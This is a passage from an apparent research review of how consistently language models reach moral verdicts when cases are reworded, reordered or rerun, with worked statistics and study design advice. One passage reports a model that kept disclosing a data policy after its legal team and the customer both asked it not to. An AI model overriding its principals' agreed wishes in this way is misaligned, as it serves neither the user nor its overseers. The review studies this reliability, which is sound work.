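The practical approach is to vary facts in combination. Ten facts that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the case, and running each version 100 times takes 102,400 runs. That is feasible with a language model but not with human participants, because the study would need a great many of them or each would have to judge many versions. Most experimenters choose a few facts and test every combination of those.

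### Raising the stakes for nine models

The main experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is a grid of this kind. Libert and colleagues had nine language models play an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering, in three invented workplaces. Each scenario ended in a choice to act or not, and they considered both choices defensible.

| Scenario | The choice | What rose over five levels |
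|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Whether to stop a leak at an engineer's request, against instructions to wait for approval | The harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
| Smart-home support | Whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had declined one over cost | The price, from a trivial fee to half the monthly pension |
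| Financial service | Whether to explain the data policy to a customer or only link to it | The sensitivity of the data, from a name and email address to medical records |

They crossed the five levels with five complete rewrites of each scenario and three "dominance" conditions. One condition left the dilemma open. In the other two, extra information showed that everyone affected and everyone with authority agreed, either on acting or on not acting. For example, a manager might give the agent in the chemical scenario permission to intervene. The rewrites tested invariance, the levels tested steps along a scale, and the extra information supplied a new, decisive reason. Each model made 100 decisions in every open version and 20 in every settled one, for 94,500 in all.

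The *stability* score measures how much the verdict rate varies between rewrites at the same level, and a perfectly stable model scores 1. Suppose five retellings of the library case produce closure rates of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent. The variance of these rates (as fractions of 1) is 0.025. With 100 runs per retelling, chance would account for about 0.002 of that, leaving 0.023. One divides this by 0.30, the largest variance five rates can have (two at zero and three at 100 per cent, or the reverse), averages the result over levels, takes the square root and subtracts it from 1. If every level looked like this one, stability would be 1 − √(0.023/0.30), or about 0.72.

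The largest gap between rewrites at a single level was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made one choice almost every time in one telling and almost never in another telling of the same facts. GPT-5.4 reached 97 points, and eight of the nine models exceeded 50 in at least one scenario. The ninth, Mistral Large, had a largest gap of 46 points. These figures are each model's largest gap across fifteen combinations of scenario and level, so they overstate the typical effect. Chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 20 points for a model whose true rate was 50 per cent throughout, so it explains only a modest part of these gaps.

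The *monotonicity* score measures how consistently the closure rate moves in one direction as need rises. Suppose the closure rates at five rising levels of need, averaged over rewrites, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The rate rises by 0.6 overall, but its individual steps of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1.0. The score before noise correction is the net change divided by the total movement, here 0.6. If the rate had risen at every step, the score would be 1.

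The correction removes the back-and-forth movement expected from chance alone. With 500 decisions at each level, that is about 0.07 in this example, and subtracting it from the total gives a score of 0.6/0.93, or about 0.65. If the back-and-forth movement is no larger than chance would produce, the score is 1.

Libert and colleagues found few reversals, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9. In the chemical scenario, models became more willing to intervene as the harm grew, except those that already gave almost the same answer every time. In the smart-home scenario, the better choice changes with the price, because a cheap upgrade might help the customer while an expensive one would hurt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest, a plausible example of a justified flip. GPT-5.4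 recommended it less and less often up to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth, where the price was half the pension. That increase is hard to defend on any view of the customer's interests.

A high score is less reassuring than these results suggest. A model that ignores the stakes scores 1, as does one that moves steadily in the wrong direction, for example by becoming more willing to close the library as the number of homeless families falls. Libert and colleagues count movement in both directions because they don't want to assume which choice is right, but hardly anyone would dispute the direction in the library case. The score can also be lower for small fluctuations than for large ones if the small ones end where they began. Rates of 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 score zero because there is no net change, while 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 score about a third.

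### Models that miss a decisive change

The settled versions of the three scenarios tested whether models respond to a new reason. Libert and colleagues scored this with *Pareto viability*, defined as 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of settled cases in which the model chose the option everyone preferred. Guessing scores 0, and always choosing that option scores 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 in the financial scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 because it often kept telling customers about the data policy, as it had virtually every time in the open version. It did so even after the legal team had warned it that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

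A score of 0.43 means that the model chose correctly in about 71 per cent of settled cases. In half of those cases everyone wanted disclosure, which was already the model's habit. If it got all of these right, it held back in only about 43 per cent of the cases where everyone wanted it to. An experimenter who had measured only the open version would have mistaken this habit for a firm view.

Older models failed in a cruder way. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reworded 30 short moral scenarios for which earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings closely matched people's. Each new version changed only a few words, sometimes a single letter, but described a very different act. 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated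 both.

| Original act | Altered act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51, then 1.22 | −3.80, then −3.90 |
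| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to the campaign to free the guilty as to the campaign to free the innocent, and it condemned a runner for trying to win a race by running. Its rating rose when the scenario changed from cats to rats, but not enough to count as approval. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1. CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments, was only slightly closer to people than Llama, at 1.25.

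Schröder and colleagues call their edits rewordings, but in this comparison they count as changes of fact, and most of them replace the central reason in the case. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and altered scenarios had a correlation of 0.99, while people's had a correlation of 0.54. The label matters because an experimenter who measured the edits by the number of words changed would treat them as a test of invariance and wrongly conclude that the model was robust and people were erratic.

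The researchers' explanation is that models generalise across similar text and do not track similarity of meaning. A more charitable explanation is that the model treated "shave" as a misprint of "shame" and answered the question it took to be intended. The researchers anticipated this and told both people and models that some items would seem bizarre but were not errors. GPT-4o-mini may have discounted the warning, but a deliberator that replaces the facts it is given with more familiar ones will miss real changes.

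People's average ratings are not a perfect standard either. Participants gave a positive rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests some of them read as carelessly as the models. A few of the altered acts are also so odd that it is unclear what a good rating would be, but that doubt does not apply to the cases of the convicted prisoners or the marathon.

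The bigger limitation is that these four models are much older than most of those Libert and colleagues tested, and a current model would probably notice the difference between "rightfully" and "wrongfully". Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, failed after several messages had spelled out the change, so a misread word is an unlikely cause. Libert and colleagues attribute the failure to a commitment to transparency so strong that the model would not set it aside.

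## Does stability under one kind of change predict stability under another?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently disclosed the data policy, which hid its failure to respond when the facts changed. Consistent answers across seeds can also hide instability under changes that shouldn't matter, such as new wording.

Suppose a model answers "yes, close the branch" in 90 per cent of runs on wording A of the opening question and in 10 per cent of runs on wording B. Two runs on A disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A run on A and a run on B both produce "yes" in 9 per cent of pairs and both produce "no" in another 9 per cent, so they disagree 82 per cent of the time. A million runs on A would measure its verdict rate to within a fraction of a point, but B's rate could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

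Stability under rewording also does not guarantee stability across repeated runs. A procedure that decides by tossing a coin reaches each verdict at the same rate under any wording, but two runs of it disagree half the time.

### When two harmless changes combine

Changes can interact, so testing each kind separately doesn't solve the problem. The figures in this invented example are the share of runs that end in "yes".

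| Wording | Need listed first | Promise listed first |
|---|---|---|
| A: "May the city close the branch?" | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| B: "May the city close the branch it promised to keep?" | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |

Wording B adds no facts, because the promise is already on the list of considerations. But a model that reads about the promise in the question and again at the top of the list may settle on "no" before it reads about the families.

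An experimenter who starts from wording A with the need first will see no effect if she changes only the order or only the wording, but the rate falls by 80 points if she changes both. A colleague who starts from wording B would find that changing the order alone shifts the rate by 80 points. Both results are correct, because the effect of order on this model depends on the wording. The average effect of order, 40 points, describes neither row of the table.

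Studies of prompt changes have reached similar conclusions. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt change on each pairing of a model with a set of questions, some factual and some about beliefs. The kind of change made a significant difference in every pairing, so robustness varied with the model, the questions and the change. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a method for testing models that grade texts. The method checks a grading prompt with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully reworded or reordered prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

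Even changes of the same general type can have different effects. Among the irrelevant additions that Kilov and colleagues tried, positive texts altered the number of moral features a model listed more consistently than the others did. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also found that a model's score on one workplace scenario did not predict its score on another.

### Everyday disputes rewritten eleven ways

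*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison on moral cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 disputes that people posted online between January and March 2025. Four models judged who was at fault in each: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They could also answer that the story gave too little information.

Each model then judged eleven rewritten versions of every dispute. Three had surface edits, two had a changed point of view, and six had an added persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped and the noise floor the researchers reported.

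| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 per cent | 17.2 per cent | 12.1 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 per cent | 22.8 per cent | 10.7 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 per cent | 27.0 per cent | 10.6 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 per cent | 30.2 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
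| All four | 7.5 per cent | 24.3 per cent | 10.8 per cent | 8.3 per cent |

A model's stability under one kind of change is a poor guide to its stability under another. GPT-4.1 flipped least often of the four models when the point of view changed and most often when the story contained a persuasion cue, while Qwen2.5 did the opposite. DeepSeek's repeated runs disagreed more than three times as often as GPT-4.1's, yet surface edits flipped the two models' verdicts at almost the same rate. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the differences under persuasion cues are small.

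Persuasion cues also don't test invariance alone, because they can add morally relevant facts. A narrator who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" reports a habit of overreacting, which may deserve more blame than a single lapse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that flips here could be reasonable responses to new evidence. GPT-4.1 may therefore be the model in that column most responsive to evidence, rather than the most fragile.

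### What the flip rates count

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise floor, but they calculated the flip rate and the noise floor differently. For the flip rate, they compared one verdict on the rewritten story with the majority verdict from three runs on the original. For the noise floor, they counted the dilemmas in which those three original runs were not unanimous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one run has to differ from a majority, so the noise floor looks too high for a fair comparison with the flip rate.

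We can estimate the size of the mismatch. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a dilemma and gives the less common one with probability *q*. Three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). A fourth run on the same text departs from their majority with probability *q*(1 − *q*) × [1 + 4*q*(1 − *q*)], which is always between a third and two thirds as large. Chance alone would therefore produce flip rates in these ranges:

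| Model | Flips expected from chance | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 to 2.6 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 to 4.1 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 to 8.9 per cent | 8.2 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.3 to 6.5 per cent | 7.6 per cent |

DeepSeek is the only model whose verdict flips under surface changes could be pure chance. In the other three models, changing the weather or cutting a background sentence seems to have flipped a few per cent of verdicts.

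Much of the supposed effect of point of view, by contrast, may come from changes to the question and labels. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept them that way. It removed references to the online community and replaced the question "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?". The labels the models chose from changed to match. This rewrite flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the one that moved the story into the third person. The two questions aren't equivalent, since someone can be at fault for a missed appointment without being an asshole.

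The abstract reports that 37.9 per cent of dilemmas survived surface edits but flipped with the point of view. This figure should be treated with caution, because the body of the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted these dilemmas and gives the same number for something else. If a flip by any of the four models on either rewrite was enough, each dilemma had eight chances to flip. The body also reports that 59.0 per cent of dilemmas had no surface flips. On this reading, about 64 per cent of those dilemmas flipped at least once in eight point-of-view judgments, whereas chance would produce at least one flip in at most a little over a third. The contrast probably holds, but it describes four models together and may be much weaker for any one of them.

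The largest effects came from the format of the answer. On 100 unedited stories, 22.8 per cent of verdicts changed when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts. When the researchers sent only the story, without the instructions or the list of possible verdicts, 55.0 per cent changed.

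These rates come from a sample that the researchers balanced by verdict, so GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of its stories. Such verdicts flip far more often than verdicts against the other party, which make up more than half of the full collection, so the format effects would probably be smaller on a typical batch of stories. The 55 per cent figure has two further problems. A separate model sorted the free replies into the five categories, and it agreed with each of two human annotators only about half the time, while the annotators agreed with each other two thirds of the time. Also, a model that gives practical advice to someone who hasn't asked for a verdict is not contradicting an earlier verdict.

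### Training away one kind of instability

If stability came from a general skill in moral judgment, a model that became more stable under one kind of change should also become more stable under others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a small version of Google's Gemma 4 (about four billion parameters) before and after training it to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no act could satisfy both competing duties.

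For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them in pairs, and training reinforced the winning arguments. The model judged every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then tested the model on dilemmas, advice requests and fables that it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
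| Verdict flips when two options swap places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3 per cent | 44.0 per cent |
| Accepts the user's framing, as scored by the model itself | 5.2 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Accepts the user's framing, as scored by a larger model | 54.3 per cent | 58.6 per cent |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 per cent | 53.4 per cent |

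Training more than halved the effect of option order. But when each side told the same dispute, the model still sided with the narrator both times almost as often as before. It also became slightly more likely to take the user's premises for granted, though the two scorers' estimates of how often this happens differ tenfold, so only the direction of the change is credible. The narrator result is firmer because scoring it took no judgment by a model. It is also the closest to a perturbation test, since a model that sides with whoever is speaking gives opposite verdicts on the same dispute.

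Prompting produced a more extreme version of the same split. When the researchers showed the untrained model four chosen examples instead, order changed only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases by its own scoring. It also sided with the narrator less often (26.8 per cent), so different kinds of stability can improve together, or one can improve while another worsens.

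Stability under changes in order didn't even transfer from one task to another. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preference switched with the order of the pair in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplies. They trained each version of one small model only once, though two variants of the training gave the same pattern. Order flips may have dropped partly because the model, which chose its words partly by chance, had become more decisive and so less random. But the experiment shows that developers can train for one invariance without gaining the others. Once a developer has trained a model directly for stability under order, its success on that test is weak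 evidence of how it would respond to a new wording.

### Close cases are fragile under every change

On the other hand, cases that divide a model's repeated runs should also be the ones where a new wording or order can change the verdict. Suppose a rewording always lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2. A dilemma on which the model says "yes" 99 per cent of the time falls to 93 per cent, a change hardly anyone would notice. A dilemma at 73 per cent, which starts closer to an even split, falls to 27 per cent, and the majority verdict flips.

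In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's disputes, for example, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then tried to make him more sympathetic by replacing his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", but three of the four models blamed him.

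To test the link, the researchers ran 200 of the disputes 15 times on each model at a temperature of 0.4. They used 14 runs to measure how much the verdicts varied and held out the other as the baseline for counting flips. Otherwise, one odd run could raise both the measured disagreement and the number of flips. The correlation between disagreement and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the held-out figures are safer. Squaring them shows that disagreement between repeated runs accounts for between 5 and 24 per cent of the variation in flip rates.

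Even that link is partly automatic, because when a model's runs on a dilemma already disagree, a run on a rewritten version will often differ from the baseline run whether or not the rewrite had any effect. The measure of disagreement is *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five verdicts. We can compare the fitted curves with chance if we assume that the model's runs split between two verdicts.

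| Normalized entropy | Split between two verdicts | Flips expected from chance | Flips predicted by the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 98 to 2 | 3 per cent | 15 to 25 per cent |
| 0.4 | About 65 to 35 | 45 per cent | 35 to 55 per cent |

Chance can explain most or all of the flips in the divided dilemmas. It explains few of the flips in the nearly unanimous ones, so the rewrites must have caused most of those. At least for these models and this way of counting flips, this weakens the idea that perturbations have most of their effect in close cases. Even where repeated runs almost always agreed, roughly one rewrite in five changed the verdict, so agreement across runs is only a limited sign that a verdict will survive rewriting.

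Low temperature may be part of the reason. If a verdict depends on a choice between two words, a model that picks one of them 84 per cent of the time at temperature 1 will pick it 98 per cent of the time at 0.4. The model's underlying preference is the same at both temperatures, but repeated runs at 0.4 make the case look settled.

Other evidence for shared fragility doesn't depend on counting flips this way. Huang found that a yes/no bias was largest where a model was nearly undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that models that reason at length before answering often reconsider their first thoughts, and do so on the same disputes. Different models agreed only 24.6 per cent of the time where reconsideration was frequent, compared with 81.7 per cent where it was rare. Some disputes seem to be hard for every model, and any small influence can sway the answer to a hard dispute.

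*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between risky options, offers a possible common cause. Newer models were more stable, and the tentative explanation is that a model's choices hold steady when the situation lets it commit to a single governing norm. In the library case, if a bequest legally bound the city to keep the building as a library, a model could apply that rule under any wording or order. With only need on one side and a promise on the other, no single norm decides, so incidental features of the text would have more influence. The explanation also suggests that the flip rates of the four models above, all at least a year old, overstate how often current models would flip on clear cases, but it is less reassuring about cases like the library.

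An experimenter can therefore use repeated runs as a warning. If a model's runs on the library case split 65 to 35, she should expect its verdict to change after almost any edit, and she can learn very little about that edit from a flip on a single rerun. But agreement across runs doesn't show that a verdict is stable under other changes. Even after twenty unanimous runs, she still needs to test a new order, and a model with a low noise floor isn't necessarily more robust to wording than another model.

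### From single verdicts to long deliberation

Most of these results concern a model that reads a case and answers once. An idealization procedure has many steps, and an effect on the first answer can shrink or grow in later ones.

Suppose a deliberator considers the library case for twenty rounds, with a 5 per cent chance in each round of switching between "close" and "keep". With one wording it starts at "close" in 90 per cent of runs, and with another in 10 per cent. The 80-point gap shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 10 points after twenty rounds. An experimenter who tested only the first verdict would have rejected a procedure whose final verdict barely depends on the wording.

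Now suppose the deliberator is equally likely to start at "close" or "keep" under either wording, but rereads the question in every round. Under one wording, it has a 6 per cent chance per round of switching to "close" and a 4 per cent chance of switching to "keep". Under the other, these chances are reversed. After one round the verdict rates differ by 2 points, which would be hard to detect without thousands of runs. After twenty rounds they differ by about 18 points. Language models usually have the opening question in their context at every step, so this second case may be the more realistic one.

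Nobody has measured these switching rates for moral deliberation, and other evidence is mixed. In the committees that Shimao and colleagues studied, full deliberation was often more fragile than a one-shot vote, though not in every scenario. Time to reflect did not detectably reduce the effect of order among the philosophers who judged the runaway boxcar.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. In the cleanest comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured answer formats 69.2 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8 per cent without it. For DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary models, the figures were 61.3 and 58.6 per cent. Reasoning longer before a single answer made almost no difference to consistency across formats, but it is not the same as deliberation in which a model hears objections,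 learns facts and revises over many rounds.

The effect of a change can also depend on when it comes in a conversation, which single-verdict tests can't capture. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disrupted eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, at early, middle and late points in long scientific conversations. One kind of disruption had a measured effect on the validity of the reasoning of 35 to 49 per cent across models when it came early, and 81 to 90 per cent when it came in the middle. Another kind had an effect of less than 15 per cent for every model, whenever it came. Science has clearer standards than moral argument, but an objection to closing the library might likewise matter much more in round ten than in round one.

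Single verdicts are still useful evidence about longer deliberations. If a new answer format can change a model's verdict on the library, it may do so at the end of a deliberation too, because the last step of a run is a single verdict on a longer text. Repeated single verdicts can also identify cases where the model has no firm starting view, which is where small influences during deliberation can matter most. Stability in single verdicts is weaker evidence than instability, because a model that gives the same answer under fifty wordings could still be led to different conclusions by its own early arguments.

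The noise an experimenter measures in a long deliberation depends on whether she resamples only the final verdict or reruns the whole deliberation. Suppose 70 per cent of deliberations produce a transcript that favours closing the branch, 30 per cent produce one that favours keeping it, and the model gives the verdict its transcript favours 99 per cent of the time. If she saves one transcript and repeatedly samples the final verdict, two verdicts will differ about 2 per cent of the time. If she reruns the whole deliberation each time, they will differ about 42 per cent of the time.

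## How should perturbations be chosen and the results reported?

After deciding which part of a deliberation to rerun, an experimenter still has many choices to make, and she can easily make them to suit the results. She may decide that whoever put the promise first was stressing it if a new order reverses the verdict on the library, or that the bequest was a minor detail if it changes nothing. In studies that use language models to label texts, researchers could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit themselves, according to a re-analysis cited in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

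### Writing down the expected response

Before the first run, the experimenter should therefore write down how the verdict rate ought to respond to each change, and why. The rate might be required to stay the same, allowed to move in only one direction, or allowed to move in either.

| Change to the library case | Expected response of "yes, close it" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | None | A random number is no reason |
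| Promise listed before need | None | The considerations are the same, and the text says that their order is random |
| "Close" becomes "shut" | None | The question is the same |
| Thirty-nine families, not forty | May fall, must not rise | The need shrinks slightly |
| Bequest added | Must fall | It is a strong new reason against closing |
| Persona that puts promises first | Free | The deliberator starts from other values |

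Software engineers use a similar method, *metamorphic testing*, for programs whose correct output they don't know. They check whether two outputs relate as they should. For example, on a map without one-way streets, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A, whatever that distance is.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language software in a method called CheckList. In an *invariance test*, they changed something irrelevant, such as the city named in a tweet to an airline, and expected the program's rating of the tweet as positive or negative to stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, they added a phrase such as "You are lame." and expected the rating not to become more positive. Google's commercial service failed 20.8 per cent of the location tests and 34.6 per cent of the negative-phrase tests.

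Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies them to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses the same logic for its stability and monotonicity scores.

CheckList's directional test is lenient, because a program that ignores "You are lame." passes it. This leniency is reasonable for a small step, such as one family fewer. For the bequest, the experimenter should require the rate to fall, because otherwise a model that ignores the bequest will pass.

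An experimenter who reports no shift should also state the largest shift she would accept and run enough repeats to rule out a larger one. With 100 runs of each version and a verdict rate near 50 per cent, a standard significance test would miss a true shift of ten percentage points about seven times in ten. Reducing the margin of error on the difference to five points takes about 770 runs of each version.

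"Free" is the easiest label to abuse, since no result can count against it. It suits a persona with new values and changes that mix evidence with rhetoric, such as a narrator's remark that most people think he overreacted. For mixed changes, though, it is better to test the evidence and the rhetoric separately and make a prediction for each.

### Checking the variants

A prediction is useful only if the variant changes what the experimenter thinks it does. Messing tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, using five versions of the instructions. One version was mistakenly missing the request for a letter as the answer, and many replies to it hit the length limit before they finished. Messing excluded that version, and wording then accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average score. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies wrong,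 the figure would have been 70 per cent.

His rule requires variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. An experimenter can apply this rule to the text before any run. If she drops variants after seeing that they give odd results, she is again choosing her findings.

Formatting rules can't settle whether "promised" and "said it would" describe the same commitment, so moral cases need human readers too. Published audits report different figures, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement between readers. Three people judged whether pairs of prompts set the same task, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the readers were consistent, but not that they approved the variants, since they could also agree that a variant was faulty.

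In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people divided up 1,072 pairs of questions and marked whether the two questions in each pair asked exactly the same thing. Their answers matched those of an automatic filter in 96.9 to 98.0 per cent of cases, depending on the set of questions. These figures measure agreement between people and software, not between one person and another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports agreement above 92 per cent in an audit of about 1,250 pairs. The two papers give the same number of pairs for three of the question sets, so the audits are probably not independent.

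Whether one faulty variant in every thirty or forty is too many depends on how often verdicts flip. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and found none in which the conflict had changed. If 3 per cent of all the rewrites were faulty, the reviewers would still have had about a one in twenty chance of finding none. If every faulty rewrite also flipped a verdict, they would account for two fifths of the 7.5 per cent of verdicts that flipped after surface edits.

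Experimenters who need thousands of variants usually have a language model write them, and often have a model check them too. Kilov and colleagues compare letting models judge each other's moral sensitivity to "having the students mark each other's homework". A model that treats "promised" and "said it would" as equivalent will swap one for the other when writing variants, then approve the swap when checking them.

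Having the model under test do the checking is worse, because it will tend to approve rewordings that it treats alike and reject those that it reads differently, which removes the variants on which it would have failed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided part of this problem by not testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote their variants. *Same Question, Different Answers* also tried keeping only paraphrases that several models accepted. The models it gives as examples, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, both come from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes.

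It is safer to use models from three different companies, one to write the variants, one to filter them and one to take the test, and to have people check a sample. The experimenter can add to the sample a few variants that she knows are faulty, to see whether the checkers notice.

### Crossing the changes

Wording and order can interact, so the experimenter should run every wording with every order (a *crossed* design) and repeat each combination many times. Suppose she gets these rates of "yes, close the branch".

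| | Need first | Promise first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wording 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If she scores each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, the variance across all runs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She can divide it among its sources:

- Wording: the two averages, 0.8 and 0.2, each lie 0.3 from the overall average, which gives 0.3² = 0.09.
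- Order: the two averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from it, which gives 0.1² = 0.01.
- Interaction: order moves the rate by 0.2 under both wordings, so this is zero.
- Seeds: runs within a cell vary by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, or 0.15 on average.

The variance components add up to 0.25, of which wording accounts for 36 per cent, order for 4 per cent and chance for 60 per cent. In the earlier invented example, where only one of the four combinations produced a low rate, the same calculation gives 0.04 each for wording, order and their interaction, and 0.09 for chance variation between seeds.

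If she runs each combination only once, she can't separate the interaction from chance. Four runs per cell are still too few here, since chance would add about 0.009 on average to the figure for order, nearly as much as order itself contributes.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that needs fewer runs. It measures chance variation over ten seeds with one wording, and the effect of the prompt over 30 variants at temperature zero. This design could mislead in the library example. The variance from seeds would be 0.09 or 0.21, depending on which cell she chose. If temperature zero produced the more common verdict in each cell, she would see "yes" twice for wording 1 and "no" twice for wording 2, so wording would seem to explain all of the variation and order none of it.

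### Where to spend the runs

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method that divides variance in this way to find how much of a measurement's error comes from each source. The *object of measurement* is whatever the researcher wants to know about, and each source of error is a *facet*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is a typical example. Its objects are 30 students, and its facets are the writing tasks and the raters, who include two people and seven AI systems.

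A *G study* estimates the variance from each facet, and a *D study* uses the estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. Suppose a larger pilot, with many wordings and orders, gave the same figures as the example above. With *W* wordings, *O* orders and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the average verdict rate would be

0.09/*W* + 0.01/*O* + 0.15/(*W* × *O* × *R*),

plus a term for the interaction, which is zero here. The table compares four ways to spend 400 runs.

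| Wordings | Orders | Runs per combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 32 points |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 22 points |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 10 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 7 points |

An experimenter who used the design in the top row and calculated the standard error only from the scatter among her 400 runs would report about 2 points. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He scored the answers with one judging model and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, his 95 per cent intervals contained the right value only 78 per cent of the time, because more data had narrowed them around the average for that one model and prompt.

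The prompt's share of the variance in one task is no guide to its share in another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the output but only 4 per cent of the variance in its quantity. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) puts the prompt's share of the variance in models' preferences at 1 to 20 per cent. When Messing had models rate the safety of answers, wording explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variance and the choice of judging model 44 per cent. An experimenter who studies moral verdicts therefore needs her own pilot, and it should be fairly large, because even with ten wordings the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from half to three times her estimate.

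She should also say whether she wants to rank cases or measure each one. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates a separate reliability figure for each purpose. A wording that lowers the rate by 20 points in every case leaves the ranking intact, so she could still compare the library with the swimming pool. But the council wants to know about the library alone, and a 20-point drop could change the answer from "yes" to "no".

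Generalizability theory treats the variance from a facet as error, which is right for seeds, orders and equivalent wordings. But variance from the bequest reflects a response to a reason, so it shouldn't count as error.

### What one flip rate conceals

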